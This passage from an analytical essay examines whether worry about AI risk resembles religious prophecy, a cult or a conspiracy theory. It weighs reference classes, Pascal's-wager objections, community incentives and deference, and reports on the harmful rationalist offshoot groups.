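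The claim can be tested without circular reasoning by comparing the group's forecasts with those of outsiders on questions that have since been settled. The result is unfavourable for one prominent member, Eliezer Yudkowsky. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* credits him with many of the first arguments for AI risk, but presents evidence that he made a dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. His record alone doesn't settle how well the whole community forecasts. A different commenter on Briggs's post reported that when effective altruists explain why AI risk matters, one of their first answers is often that many smart people are worried. To the extent that they defer to one another, they aren't checking the conclusion independently.

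### How the choice of class decides the answer

The rule for weighing an expert's belief also shows how much a base rate matters, because evidence only multiplies a person's starting odds. Suppose two people agree that the technical evidence about AI, taken together, is 100 times more likely if AI is going to transform or destroy the world than if it isn't. One of them groups the claim with religious prophecies and starts from a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, or about 9 per cent. The other groups it with warnings about new technology and starts from 1 in 50, or odds of 1 to 49, which become 100 to 49, or about 67 per cent. They disagree about whether the claim is likely even though they agree on the evidence and its weight. To bring the first person up to 67 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 2,000 times more likely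 if the claim is true than if it is false.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to get a starting probability from a record. After *n* cases with *s* successes, the chance of success in the next case is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). To use invented figures, a record of 998 failed prophecies and no successes gives 1 in 1,000, while a record of 48 failures gives 1 in 50. Two people can therefore use the same reference class and still disagree, if one counts every preacher who ever named a date and the other counts only independent traditions. A commenter raised this problem with Briggs, suggesting that Christianity is by far the biggest messianic story and has probably inspired many of the others. The rule never gives exactly zero, which is appropriate because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

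Nobody can look back on a prophecy of human extinction that came true, so survivors would see a record without extinctions however dangerous the past had been. This doesn't account for most failed prophecies, because if a god had brought heaven, many people would have been there to see it.

The dispute about which reference class to use is older than Briggs's post. A LessWrong user called taw had argued that belief in the singularity belongs in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and he put the success rate of that class at zero. Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people can keep proposing rival classes indefinitely, which he called "reference class tennis". The table lists the classes that taw, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Briggs proposed.

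| Who | Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Prophecies, which taw says all failed | No singularity |
| Briggs | Claims that a god-like being will bring heaven or ruin | Messianic prophecies, all failed | Almost certainly no such being |
| Hanson | Jumps in the rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | An economy that doubles every week or two |
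| Yudkowsky | Changes in what does the designing | The origin of life, and the start of human design | A break so large that earlier trends mislead |

Yudkowsky offered the class in the last row only to show how easy it is to find one. He preferred to reason about causes, and he proposed trusting a base rate when the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before, which is when they said they usually finished such work. Their past experience was a better guide than their plans because the new essay was much like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from the same barrel. He argued that self-improving AI differs too much from both farming and the prophecies of Daniel to come from either barrel.

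Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to settle the argument with a base rate and had spent years on the details. He said every forecast relies on abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", so it is fair to ask how well people who used those abstractions have predicted things before. This is a good reply, because a forecaster who rejects every reference class is still generalising from past experience, but readers can't tell which experience.

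In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 exchange on a transhumanist mailing list, one participant suggested dealing with claims of uniqueness by collecting every prediction of an event that the predictor called unlike anything before it, and measuring how often such events happened. The other answered that if the right class of events isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The proposal has the advantage that its author defined the class before knowing what the count would show.

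*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) uses the same tactic against people who doubt AI risk, comparing them with sceptics elsewhere in science and sorting their arguments by the type of mistake involved. This doesn't help a reader who has yet to decide whether the doubters are mistaken. *Taboo “Outside View”* recommends dropping the term "outside view" altogether, because people now use it for many different things and abuse it easily.

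A reference class is justified when its members share the process that decides whether the claim comes true, or the process that led people to make it. Briggs's class is justified if AI forecasts come from the same unreliable source as prophecies, such as scripture or a need for salvation. He would need the same causal evidence to show this as someone making a debunking argument. The conquest of the Aztecs is a good comparison if AI would overpower people as the Spanish did, through a technological advantage that outweighs numbers.

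Anyone choosing a reference class also has to avoid counting evidence twice. Someone might move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 because AI, unlike the gods of failed prophecies, already exists and does useful work. They can't then count that fact again in the factor of 100.

A person who cannot decide between the two classes can give each a weight of one half. The starting probability is then 1.05 per cent, and the same evidence raises it to about 51 per cent. This is above the midpoint between 9 and 67 per cent, so even partial doubt about Briggs's class makes a large difference.

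### Evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers

The undergraduate essay that compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists tries to justify its choice of reference class with a rule. Under this rule, a prediction of the end of the world belongs with the failed ones unless the people making it can clearly distinguish it from them and show why the difference makes them credible. The student thinks climate scientists meet this standard because all 17 climate models in one review, published between 1970 and 2000, correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. The student thinks AI researchers don't meet it because they have often promised too much and expect a sudden break in history. The student therefore rejects Toby Ord's ranking, which gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change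 0.1 per cent.

The rule is sensible, but the student applied it unevenly. A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years pointed out that the student judged climate science by its intermediate predictions but AI research by its final catastrophe. Neither field's catastrophe has happened, and some of AI's intermediate steps came earlier than forecasters expected. Another commenter cited the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The student conceded that such cases made AI risk somewhat more credible.

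The student was 95 per cent sure that AI forecasts parallel religious narratives but unsure how much this should lower the forecasts' credibility. The parallel counts against a forecast only if false forecasts resemble religion more often than true ones do. If people raised in a Christian culture describe every enormous change with the same religious images, the parallel is not evidence either way.

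Briggs later moved towards this view. A commenter with a Chinese upbringing had found his post puzzling because it seemed to assume that something like Christianity is a human universal. Briggs answered that people from cultures shaped by the Abrahamic religions may just be using messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI. He was still just as convinced that the messianic claims were very likely wrong, but he added that this didn't justify complacency about AI.

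### Yudkowsky on the "Rapture of the Nerds"

Some Protestants teach that Christ will take believers up to heaven in an event called the Rapture. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* asks whether the singularity is just a materialist version of the Rapture, since both are expected at a specific moment and rest on faith in things unseen. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes Kurzweil's hopes of immortality with the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds", which it credits to an unkind critic. It counts Yudkowsky among those who instead "feared the day of judgment".

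Yudkowsky answered a charge of this kind in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. Horgan said he had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked why he was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying "to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people will be escapist whatever is true about computers, so their escapism is hardly evidence. If you want to know whether there are goblins in your closet, he said, you should open the door and look, not just observe that belief in goblins is childish.

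He also explained what to look for. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount *d*. The improved AI then finds further improvements worth *k* × *d*, then *k*² × *d*, and so on. If *k* stays at 0.5, the steps shrink and the total never exceeds 2*d*. If *k* stays at 1.5, then after ten further rounds a single step is about 58 times as large as the first. Yudkowsky thinks the second kind of outcome is realistic, partly because chess programs kept improving well past the human level without diminishing returns. That evidence is indirect, because AI research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess. But he acknowledged that if *k* is too small, all his institute's work on the danger will have been unnecessary, a condition that a believer relying on faith would have no reason to name.

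Parts of the Rapture charge do not apply to Yudkowsky. He told Horgan that nobody can know whether the threshold for self-improvement is near or far, that things will not go well by default, and that he had stopped using the word "singularity". The Economist's version fits him better, because he does expect ruin unless people prepare. Briggs described this form of claim, and Briggs's argument relies on a base rate, not psychoanalysis. Yudkowsky's reply to Horgan does not address that base rate.

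In the same interview, Yudkowsky used a low prior probability to argue against Mormonism. Mormons learn to expect a burning sensation in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. He put the book's prior probability at one in a billion and pointed out that people told to expect such a feeling may well have it even if the book is false, so the feeling is far too weak as evidence for the claim. A sceptic can fairly hold forecasts of superintelligence to the same standard.

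### The argument from high stakes

Many people who worry about AI don't claim that catastrophe is likely. They argue that even a modest probability of catastrophe justifies alarm, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. This argument doesn't require faith, because a person can make it while expecting everything to turn out well.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. His reasons are that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and that the possible losses include human extinction. Briggs, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the person who predicts the upheaval. Both can be right, because Bengio is asking what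 to do, whereas Briggs was asking what to believe.

By this reasoning, a precaution is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than its cost, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the fraction of that risk the precaution removes, and *L* is the loss. At the lower end of Hinton's range, 10 per cent, a precaution that removes one hundredth of the risk to eight billion people would save an expected 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, it would still save an expected 80,000. A person who largely accepts Briggs's scepticism could therefore still support substantial safety research. One commenter on his post noticed this and said the argument felt "sleazy and motivated", but could not find the mistake in it.

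Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests dealing with disagreement about the probabilities by averaging a range of values, such as those from a poll of experts. If nine experts say 0.1 per cent and one says 20 per cent, the average is about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it due to one person's answer. The result depends heavily on which experts the pollster invites, so Briggs's complaint that surveys of believers are circular applies here too.

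The usual objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, sued because they feared it might destroy the Earth. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, calls their objection "almost laughable". Yet a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and the figure becomes enormous if everyone who might ever live also counts. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs any earthly pleasure. In a variant called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to harm an astronomical number of people by magic unless you hand over your wallet, and he can offset any doubt by naming a bigger number.

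*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* identifies two flaws in Pascal's reasoning. First, many gods are possible, including one who rewards atheists and tortures believers, so the wager gives no clear advice. Second, people reason badly about minute probabilities. With practice they can manage 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they mostly confuse themselves. According to *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, the standard answer on behalf of AI safety is that the risk is closer to 1 per cent, where ordinary calculation works well enough, than to the mugger's astronomically small chance. Hinton's and Ord's estimates are higher than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky himself has consistently argued against paying the mugger.

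This answers the objection for governments, which can change the whole risk, but less completely for individuals. If 10,000 researchers together remove one hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, each of them accounts for about one chance in ten million of preventing the catastrophe. The problem of many gods also remains in a milder form, because an alarm might push rival countries to build AI faster, and we can't tell from the size of *p* whether a given precaution would help or harm.

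Some sceptics who invoke Pascal's wager object to acting on a probability that comes from argument alone, with no track record. Whether that probability is one in ten or one in a billion makes little difference to them, so pointing out that the estimates are not tiny doesn't answer their objection. Measurements could answer it, such as a value for Yudkowsky's *k* from laboratories that use AI to improve AI, or experiments that show how often advanced systems resist their operators' control.

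## Belonging, status and careers among rationalists and effective altruists

A commenter on Briggs's post said that effective altruists often point out that many smart people worry about AI. How good a reason this is for concern depends on why those people worry. A critic who says they worry because their friends and employers reward it is making a debunking argument, and has to show that the rewards exist and would have produced the worry even if AI were safe.

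Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and politics, began studying these communities in 2022 while at Princeton. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), she and four co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions through which the community recruits people and forms its ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography.

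Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that she and her colleagues started from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his exchange went bankrupt. She also interviewed people in the field. The study mostly leaves out parallel communities, so it can describe how this one sustains itself, but not whether it rewards its beliefs more than, say, economists or campaigners against biased algorithms reward theirs.

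### How a group can reward a belief

For some members, the people who share their beliefs about AI are also their friends and housemates. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), an essay in Asterisk magazine, draws on interviews with ten people from groups in and around the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Another interviewee, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. The people there helped him learn real skills and establish himself, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to charities that work on AI safety and global health.

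Someone with that history has a reason to think well of the group's ideas and something to lose by rejecting them. But people can belong without sharing the group's beliefs. Ahmed met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

Members can also gain status by seeing what others miss. Many people find the rationalist community through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts on how to think better. Brennan says the posts implicitly promise readers a place in a small elite that will shape humanity's future. Forecasting AGI offers a similar reward. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suggests in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want to have the "right" answer. She takes the danger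 seriously enough to campaign for an indefinite pause in building the most advanced systems.

Status is a healthy incentive when the group awards it for having been right. Brennan credits rationalists with correct early views about COVID-19 and with being among the first to warn about AI. But when someone makes a ten-year forecast, the group admires them for it ten years before it can check whether they were right.

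Believing that humanity's future is at stake also gives people a purpose. Blume remembered telling himself on tired mornings that the future of the observable universe "depends on me getting out of bed". Ahmed thinks the field has built a "self aggrandizing hero narrative" around work that is often ordinary, such as marking a chatbot's text so that readers can identify it. However, a sense of purpose, like anxiety, may result from the belief rather than cause it. Nor is it rewarding for the people Brennan describes, who believe that extinction is near, can't get a job preventing it, and feel that nothing else they could do matters.

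*Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. It tells people who want to recruit for the field that "dedication to the cause is critical". Ahmed describes a network of foundations, fellowships, boot camps and student groups that leads into companies, where someone working on alignment might earn $400,000. The careers site 80,000 Hours directed people to this work partly because it was neglected, but Ahmed argues that it is no longer neglected because so much money is available.

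Money can increase the number of believers working in a field without changing anyone's mind. A foundation that wants to reduce the risk from AI will hire people who think the risk is real, just as a cancer charity hires people who think cancer can be treated. Pay also doesn't rise with the strength of belief. Ahmed says that the people most certain of disaster, who want to stop development altogether, are not particularly well funded, and that much of the community's work is voluntary. If salaries do shape opinion, they should favour the view that AI is dangerous enough to need specialists but manageable enough for a company to keep building it.

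Finally, a group becomes more uniform when doubters leave. Suppose a group has 100 members, and half of them expect AGI within ten years. Each year 10 per cent of the believers leave, and so do 40 per cent of the doubters, who find the conversation tiresome. After three years, about 36 believers and 11 doubters remain. The share of believers has risen from 50 to 77 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

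A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum with several years' experience of AI safety circles described a feedback loop in which the field attracts people who already feel the danger strongly, some of them become senior and choose the research topics and grants, and newcomers then adopt their outlook. The contributor admitted to relying on impressions. Someone in the wider field disagreed, replying that colleagues there mostly call catastrophe likely enough to work on and also worry about war, pandemics and inequality. In another discussion, a participant who thought the community was overconfident about timelines said it can be hard to discuss them with someone who expects AGI in two years, because that person is understandably frightened.

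None of these contributors counted the people who left, but some doubters clearly stay. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI that takes over because its goals are wrong, but the interviewer heard more opposition to such views than expected. The interviewer concluded that outsiders may think the field is more united than it is.

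### Taylor on the pressure towards short timelines

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that incentives were distorting forecasts of AGI. She attributed most of the distortion to motivated reasoning, which people hide even from themselves, rather than to lying. She also allowed that AGI might arrive within 20 years.

Her first argument was that promising a large result soon can justify a large grant. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, but by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and some American computer scientists later said privately that their colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support.

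Taylor also argued that the field punished its critics. When the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, other researchers told him to offer an alternative. Taylor noticed that any alternative would itself be a story about how AGI might arrive, so demanding one protects short timelines whatever the evidence. Her example was weaker than her reasoning, because one of the researchers she quoted, Zachary Lipton, wrote that she had left out context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note to the essay saying so.

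Her last argument was about secrecy. She described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but withheld many of its reasons, saying they might help someone build it sooner. A well-regarded person had also discouraged her from publishing technical arguments about timelines, for the same reason. Outsiders who can't examine the reasons have to trust the organisation, though such caution can be honest. One commenter compared it to the silence of physicists who suspected that nuclear weapons were possible. Another suggested as a compromise that forecasters publish their probabilities and state how much of their reasoning is secret.

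The most damaging reply was that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Taylor denied that she could have written one. Her critic also said that most people he knew who were pushing short timelines worked for non-profits, so business incentives did not apply to them. Someone else answered that non-profits and universities also gain when a technology looks dangerous, because people then come to them for advice. When Taylor's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader welcomed it and added that start-ups often use human labour while pretending to have advanced AI. Another replied that this evidence was selective, because it left out recent successes such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go.

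Six years later, one of the commenters returned to say that the people promoting AI, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that others underrated it. The commenter was judging AI's practical usefulness, whereas Taylor's doubts were about AGI. The comment still shows the limit of her method, because she identified pressures that could make forecasts too short, but checking whether they were too short would have meant examining the technical arguments, which she chose to leave mostly to others.

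### Five believers and one source

The problem of deference can be expressed mathematically. Suppose you give a claim about AI a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. You then meet someone who believes it, and you think they are three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Your odds become 3 to 99. If you instead meet five such believers who each reached their view independently, you multiply by 3 five times, and your odds become 243 to 99.

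Now suppose that the first believer worked the matter out and the other four trust the first. Once the first believes the claim, the others will too, whether it is true or false. The factor for each of these four is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and the factor for all five is 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, which is still 3.

Most real cases lie in between, because people check what they read. Each of the other four might study the first person's argument, always accepting it if the claim is true and having an even chance of finding the flaw if the claim is false. Each acceptance then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and the total factor is 3 × 2⁴, or 48.

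| How the five came to believe | Total factor | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Each investigated independently | 243 | 71% |
| One investigated and four checked the argument | 48 | 33% |
| One investigated and four trusted the result | 3 | 3% |

The listener hears the same five voices in every row. Ahmed's account suggests that the lower rows matter here. She found that people entering the field tended to read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and that researchers post work on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by leaving academia for institutions of their own, these researchers may have lost some of its strengths along with its drawbacks. Outside reviewers may notice a flaw that everyone who learned from the same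 books would miss. The figure of 48 assumes that the four readers' mistakes are independent, and a shared education makes that less likely.

The public can make the same mistake when it counts famous names. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field, and she worries that readers will take their views for a consensus. Twenty people who learned from one another don't provide twenty separate pieces of evidence, and the same applies to twenty sceptics who rely on the same two or three critics.

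To raise the factor, Brennan suggests that before people accept something because everyone around them believes it, they either check the argument themselves or ask someone outside the group whom nobody in the group introduced to them.

### The price of belief and the rewards of doubt

For years, people lost more than they gained by believing in AGI. Ahmed's interviewees seemed to want, above all, a place where others would take them seriously and the subject carried no stigma. In *Book Review*, Aaronson praised Tom Chivers's 2019 book on the rationalists, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, as nearly the only study in which an outsider asked whether their ideas were true. He wrote that other outsiders had rated the ideas from "quirky to offensive". People who accept ridicule for a belief probably have some other reason to hold it, although the ridicule may draw them closer to the few who agree.

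The history of effective altruism is also evidence against the idea that a fashion for short timelines created the concern about AI. A Forum commenter who knew the movement in its early days at Oxford remembered people there discussing AI as a leading cause by 2014. As late as 2022, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that AGI might be more than fifty years away, and cited an estimate that it had only an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. People were giving money and years of work to the problem while their leading figures thought AGI was probably distant. They may have been wrong, but they were acting on the argument that the stakes were high.

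Doubts about AI progress can also help or hurt someone, depending on the people around them. A commenter on Taylor's essay reported that many AI researchers in 2019 preferred long timelines because these seemed scientifically respectable. Those who had lived through an "AI winter", when disappointment cut off funding, were especially afraid of hype. Taylor recounts that after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, his colleagues in the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "dared not be seen having lunch with" him.

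Sceptical stories also do well in the press. One reader of Taylor's essay pointed out that people share articles revealing that humans secretly do the work of some supposed AI, because these are surprising, while nobody shares an article about software that works as advertised. But Ahmed says that foundations sympathetic to AI safety pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms.

Academic critics also have an audience that welcomes their conclusions. The study by Ahmed and her colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's introduction argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications. A contributor who found the AI safety community sound and its influence deserved would have surprised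 the issue's readers. That is no reason to reject the study, but anyone who discounts the views of AI safety researchers because of their social setting should treat their critics the same way.

The two communities also publish a good deal of self-criticism. Taylor, Elmore and the contributor who described the loop all wrote on the community's own forums, and Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, criticised groups that grew out of it. This openness is evidence against the claim that these groups forbid doubt, though it doesn't show whether the criticism changes anything. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The proposed code would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to find faults in their work, so that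 outsiders could check claims without trusting anyone.

### Data that would separate reward from evidence

Surveys could measure social pressure directly. A researcher could ask members of these communities for their AGI timelines, randomly assigning them to answer anonymously or under their own names. If the timelines in signed answers are consistently shorter, some people are saying what they think the group wants to hear. In a university department that scorns talk of AGI, the signed timelines might be longer than the anonymous ones.

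That experiment would miss people whom the group has sincerely persuaded. To study them, an investigator could use a fellowship programme that scores its applicants and compare those who only just won a place with those who only just missed one, since the two groups should be much alike. If the winners' timelines shorten more over the following year, the fellowship probably caused the difference, but it could have done so through friends and money or through good arguments. To help distinguish these, the investigator would also ask both groups for predictions that come due within the year, such as how well new systems will score on a particular test. If the winners become more accurate, they have learned something about AI, but if they only become more confident, they probably picked up that confidence from their new friends.

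If someone's timelines lengthen after they lose a job in AI safety, and nothing has happened in AI to explain the change, the job was probably helping to sustain their belief that advanced AI was close. If their timelines stay the same, they probably had their own reasons for believing it.

Ahmed suggests a slower test. Some of the people she studied expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years, and she wonders whether they will have "some new excuse" when the time is up. The challenge is fair as long as it also applies to sceptics, some of whose predictions about what AI would be unable to do have failed. People on either side who respond to evidence will change their minds when their forecasts fail.

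### The groups that became dangerous

Critics who call these communities a cult can point to several small groups that grew out of them. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs. Some did no harm beyond their bad opinions, but three did serious harm.

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, used ideas from a role-playing game to teach members to ignore social norms. According to Brennan's interviewees, he taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives, and members had their sexual boundaries violated and were coerced into taking drugs. One interviewee thought the cynicism had done more damage than the violations or the coercion.

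Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers questioned one another about their own minds in sessions that could last hours. Some began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and over time many came to take the occult literally. The organisation split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

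The Zizians are a loose group of vegan, anarchist transhumanists around a blogger named Lasota, known as Ziz. Brennan links them to six violent deaths. The newsletter writer Max Read says the group is "implicated in at least six murders", which is too strong if he means the same deaths, because one of the dead was a Zizian. According to Leslie, that person and a Border Patrol agent died in a gun battle in Vermont, and the parents of another member were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Brennan also writes that Zizians stabbed their landlord with a sword, and that Maximilian Snyder allegedly murdered Curtis Lind, the main witness in the case against several of them. These are accusations against particular people, and membership of the group is not evidence that someone took part.

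Brennan tried to explain why such groups form among people who pride themselves on clear thinking. Most of the interviewees insisted that their beliefs had mattered more than isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Scholars often look for the real cause in those conditions and treat a cult's doctrines as an excuse. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, even when the action is unusual. Long before anyone was hurt, the Zizians had argued for an obscure theory of decision-making under which one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan thinks they turned to violence because they accepted this theory.

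The Sequences attract people who hope that better thinking will solve serious problems in their lives. Many members of the harmful groups were also ill, poor or estranged from their families, which made it hard to leave. The expectation of AGI put more pressure on them. One interviewee who knew the Zizians said, "It's a story in which they matter." A person who believes that extinction is close, and that their own depression keeps them from helping, may agree to almost anything that promises to fix the depression.

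Brennan interviewed only ten people, chosen from those who could be reached, so the sample isn't representative. But Brennan also looked at groups that turned out well. The residents of Benton House also believed the cause was important, and they learned to drive and found programming jobs. Within Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another. Members worried about AI both in groups that flourished and in groups that collapsed, so that worry can't be the whole explanation. Brennan thinks the difference lay largely in whether members did work that could visibly fail in the outside world.

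### Is it a cult?

A high-demand group differs from an intense workplace in how it treats dissent, outside ties and leaving. The table applies these criteria using Brennan's evidence and, for the wider community, the forum discussions.

| | Dissent | Outside ties | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lotus | Dill sent hand-picked followers to talk to anyone who objected. | He taught members to distrust successful outsiders. | Brennan describes no penalty, but some members of such groups had nowhere else to go. |
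| Leverage Research | Teams kept their work secret, so the healthier ones could not check the rest. | Researchers lived together and dated within the group, and outside friendships often faded. | Some people who left felt helpless in the wider world. |
| Zizians | Outsiders know little, because members do not talk to them. | Members tend to cut themselves off from former friends. | Brennan knows of no former members. |
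| Wider community | Members publish harsh criticism under their own names. | Many have ordinary jobs, though for some people home, work and friends overlap. | Brennan describes no penalty, though a leaver may lose friends or a career. |

Dill's way of handling objections shows how a leader can manufacture agreement. Brennan reports that when a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill asked several others about it. If three said that he was wrong and the fourth said that he was right, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. Suppose that each follower had a 60 per cent chance of siding with Dill if he was right and a 20 per cent chance if he was wrong. Support from one follower, chosen without regard to their answer, would triple the odds that he was right. But the chance that at least one of four would support him was 97 per cent if he was right and 59 per cent if he was wrong, so the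 objector should have multiplied the odds by only about 1.65. If the objector had known that the other three disagreed, the factor would have been 0.375, which would have lowered the odds that Dill was right.

Black Lotus therefore fits the description of a cult fairly well. Leverage fits in its isolation but had no single master. Interviewees told Brennan that in its worst teams everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. The Zizians' isolation also fits, but Snyder's case does not. Leslie says Snyder never met Lasota, and Brennan believes he had little contact with her beyond reading her blog. If the accusation against him is true, he acted on ideas he had read, without a group controlling his daily life.

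On this evidence, the wider community does not meet the criteria. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking explains why people call it a cult anyway, listing traits people associate with cults, such as strong beliefs outside the mainstream and a charismatic leader, and suggesting that a group with three or four of them starts to seem "cult-y" even if it lacks the rest. Rationalists plainly have unusual beliefs, and many admire Yudkowsky. But Brennan says Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages isolation, and has kept his distance from efforts to build the community. Brennan is a member and may be too kind, but is severe about the smaller groups in the same essay.

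The response to violence is another difference. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces one attack to the same "doomer" writings that once inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. AI safety insiders rebuked the attacker, and PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Leslie likewise says most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

A critic could still argue that a healthy community would not produce so many unhealthy offshoots. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more prone to abuse and violence than other people, and that their cases attract attention because the justifications are so strange. Settling this would require knowing how many people are in the rationalist community and how many joined a harmful group, along with the same two numbers for other young people in the San Francisco Bay Area who join start-ups,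 communes and self-improvement movements. Nobody in Brennan's essay has these figures. Without them, anyone who calls the whole movement a cult, as Sankar did, is judging many thousands of people by the worst few dozen.

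## Whether AGI belief works like a conspiracy theory

A belief can survive bad news without a group to enforce it if the people who hold it can explain away whatever happens. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Heaven (2025) argues that the belief that AGI is coming soon works this way. Heaven, who had reported on AI for more than ten years, wrote the article for a general audience as part of an MIT Technology Review series on the spread of conspiracy theories. He wanted readers to question an idea that companies use to justify huge spending on data centres and power plants. Forecasters who say in advance what would change their minds, and then change them when it happens, would be evidence against his claim.

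### Three marks of a conspiracy theory

According to Heaven, a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough that people keep believing in it when things go wrong. It also needs the promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI "just about checks all those boxes".

Heaven argues that belief in AGI is flexible because nobody knows how to build AGI and most people don't agree on what it is. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher whose book popularised the term, told him that he doubts today's language models could become human-level AGI, but added that "you can't prove it's not true". Heaven takes this remark as typical of conspiracy thinking. But nobody can disprove a claim that something will happen eventually, such as that Alzheimer's disease will be cured. Goertzel also fits the comparison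 poorly, because he believes in AGI but doubts the most popular route to it.

Jeremy Cohen, who researches conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University, once studied People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong. "The general consensus was that every death was a suicide," Cohen told MIT Technology Review. The comparison with AGI holds to the extent that believers have a similar explanation ready for every failed forecast.

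Belief in a hidden truth, another feature of conspiracy theories, is harder to find in AGI belief. Heaven says that researchers who take AGI for granted talk as if they know something he doesn't, but that none of them has been able to tell him what it is. He also says that "Situational Awareness", a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, divides people into those who see what is coming and those who don't. Jessica Taylor's essay describes an organisation that withheld its reasons for expecting AGI, and the charge fits that organisation, but not forecasters who publish their models and let website visitors change the assumptions.

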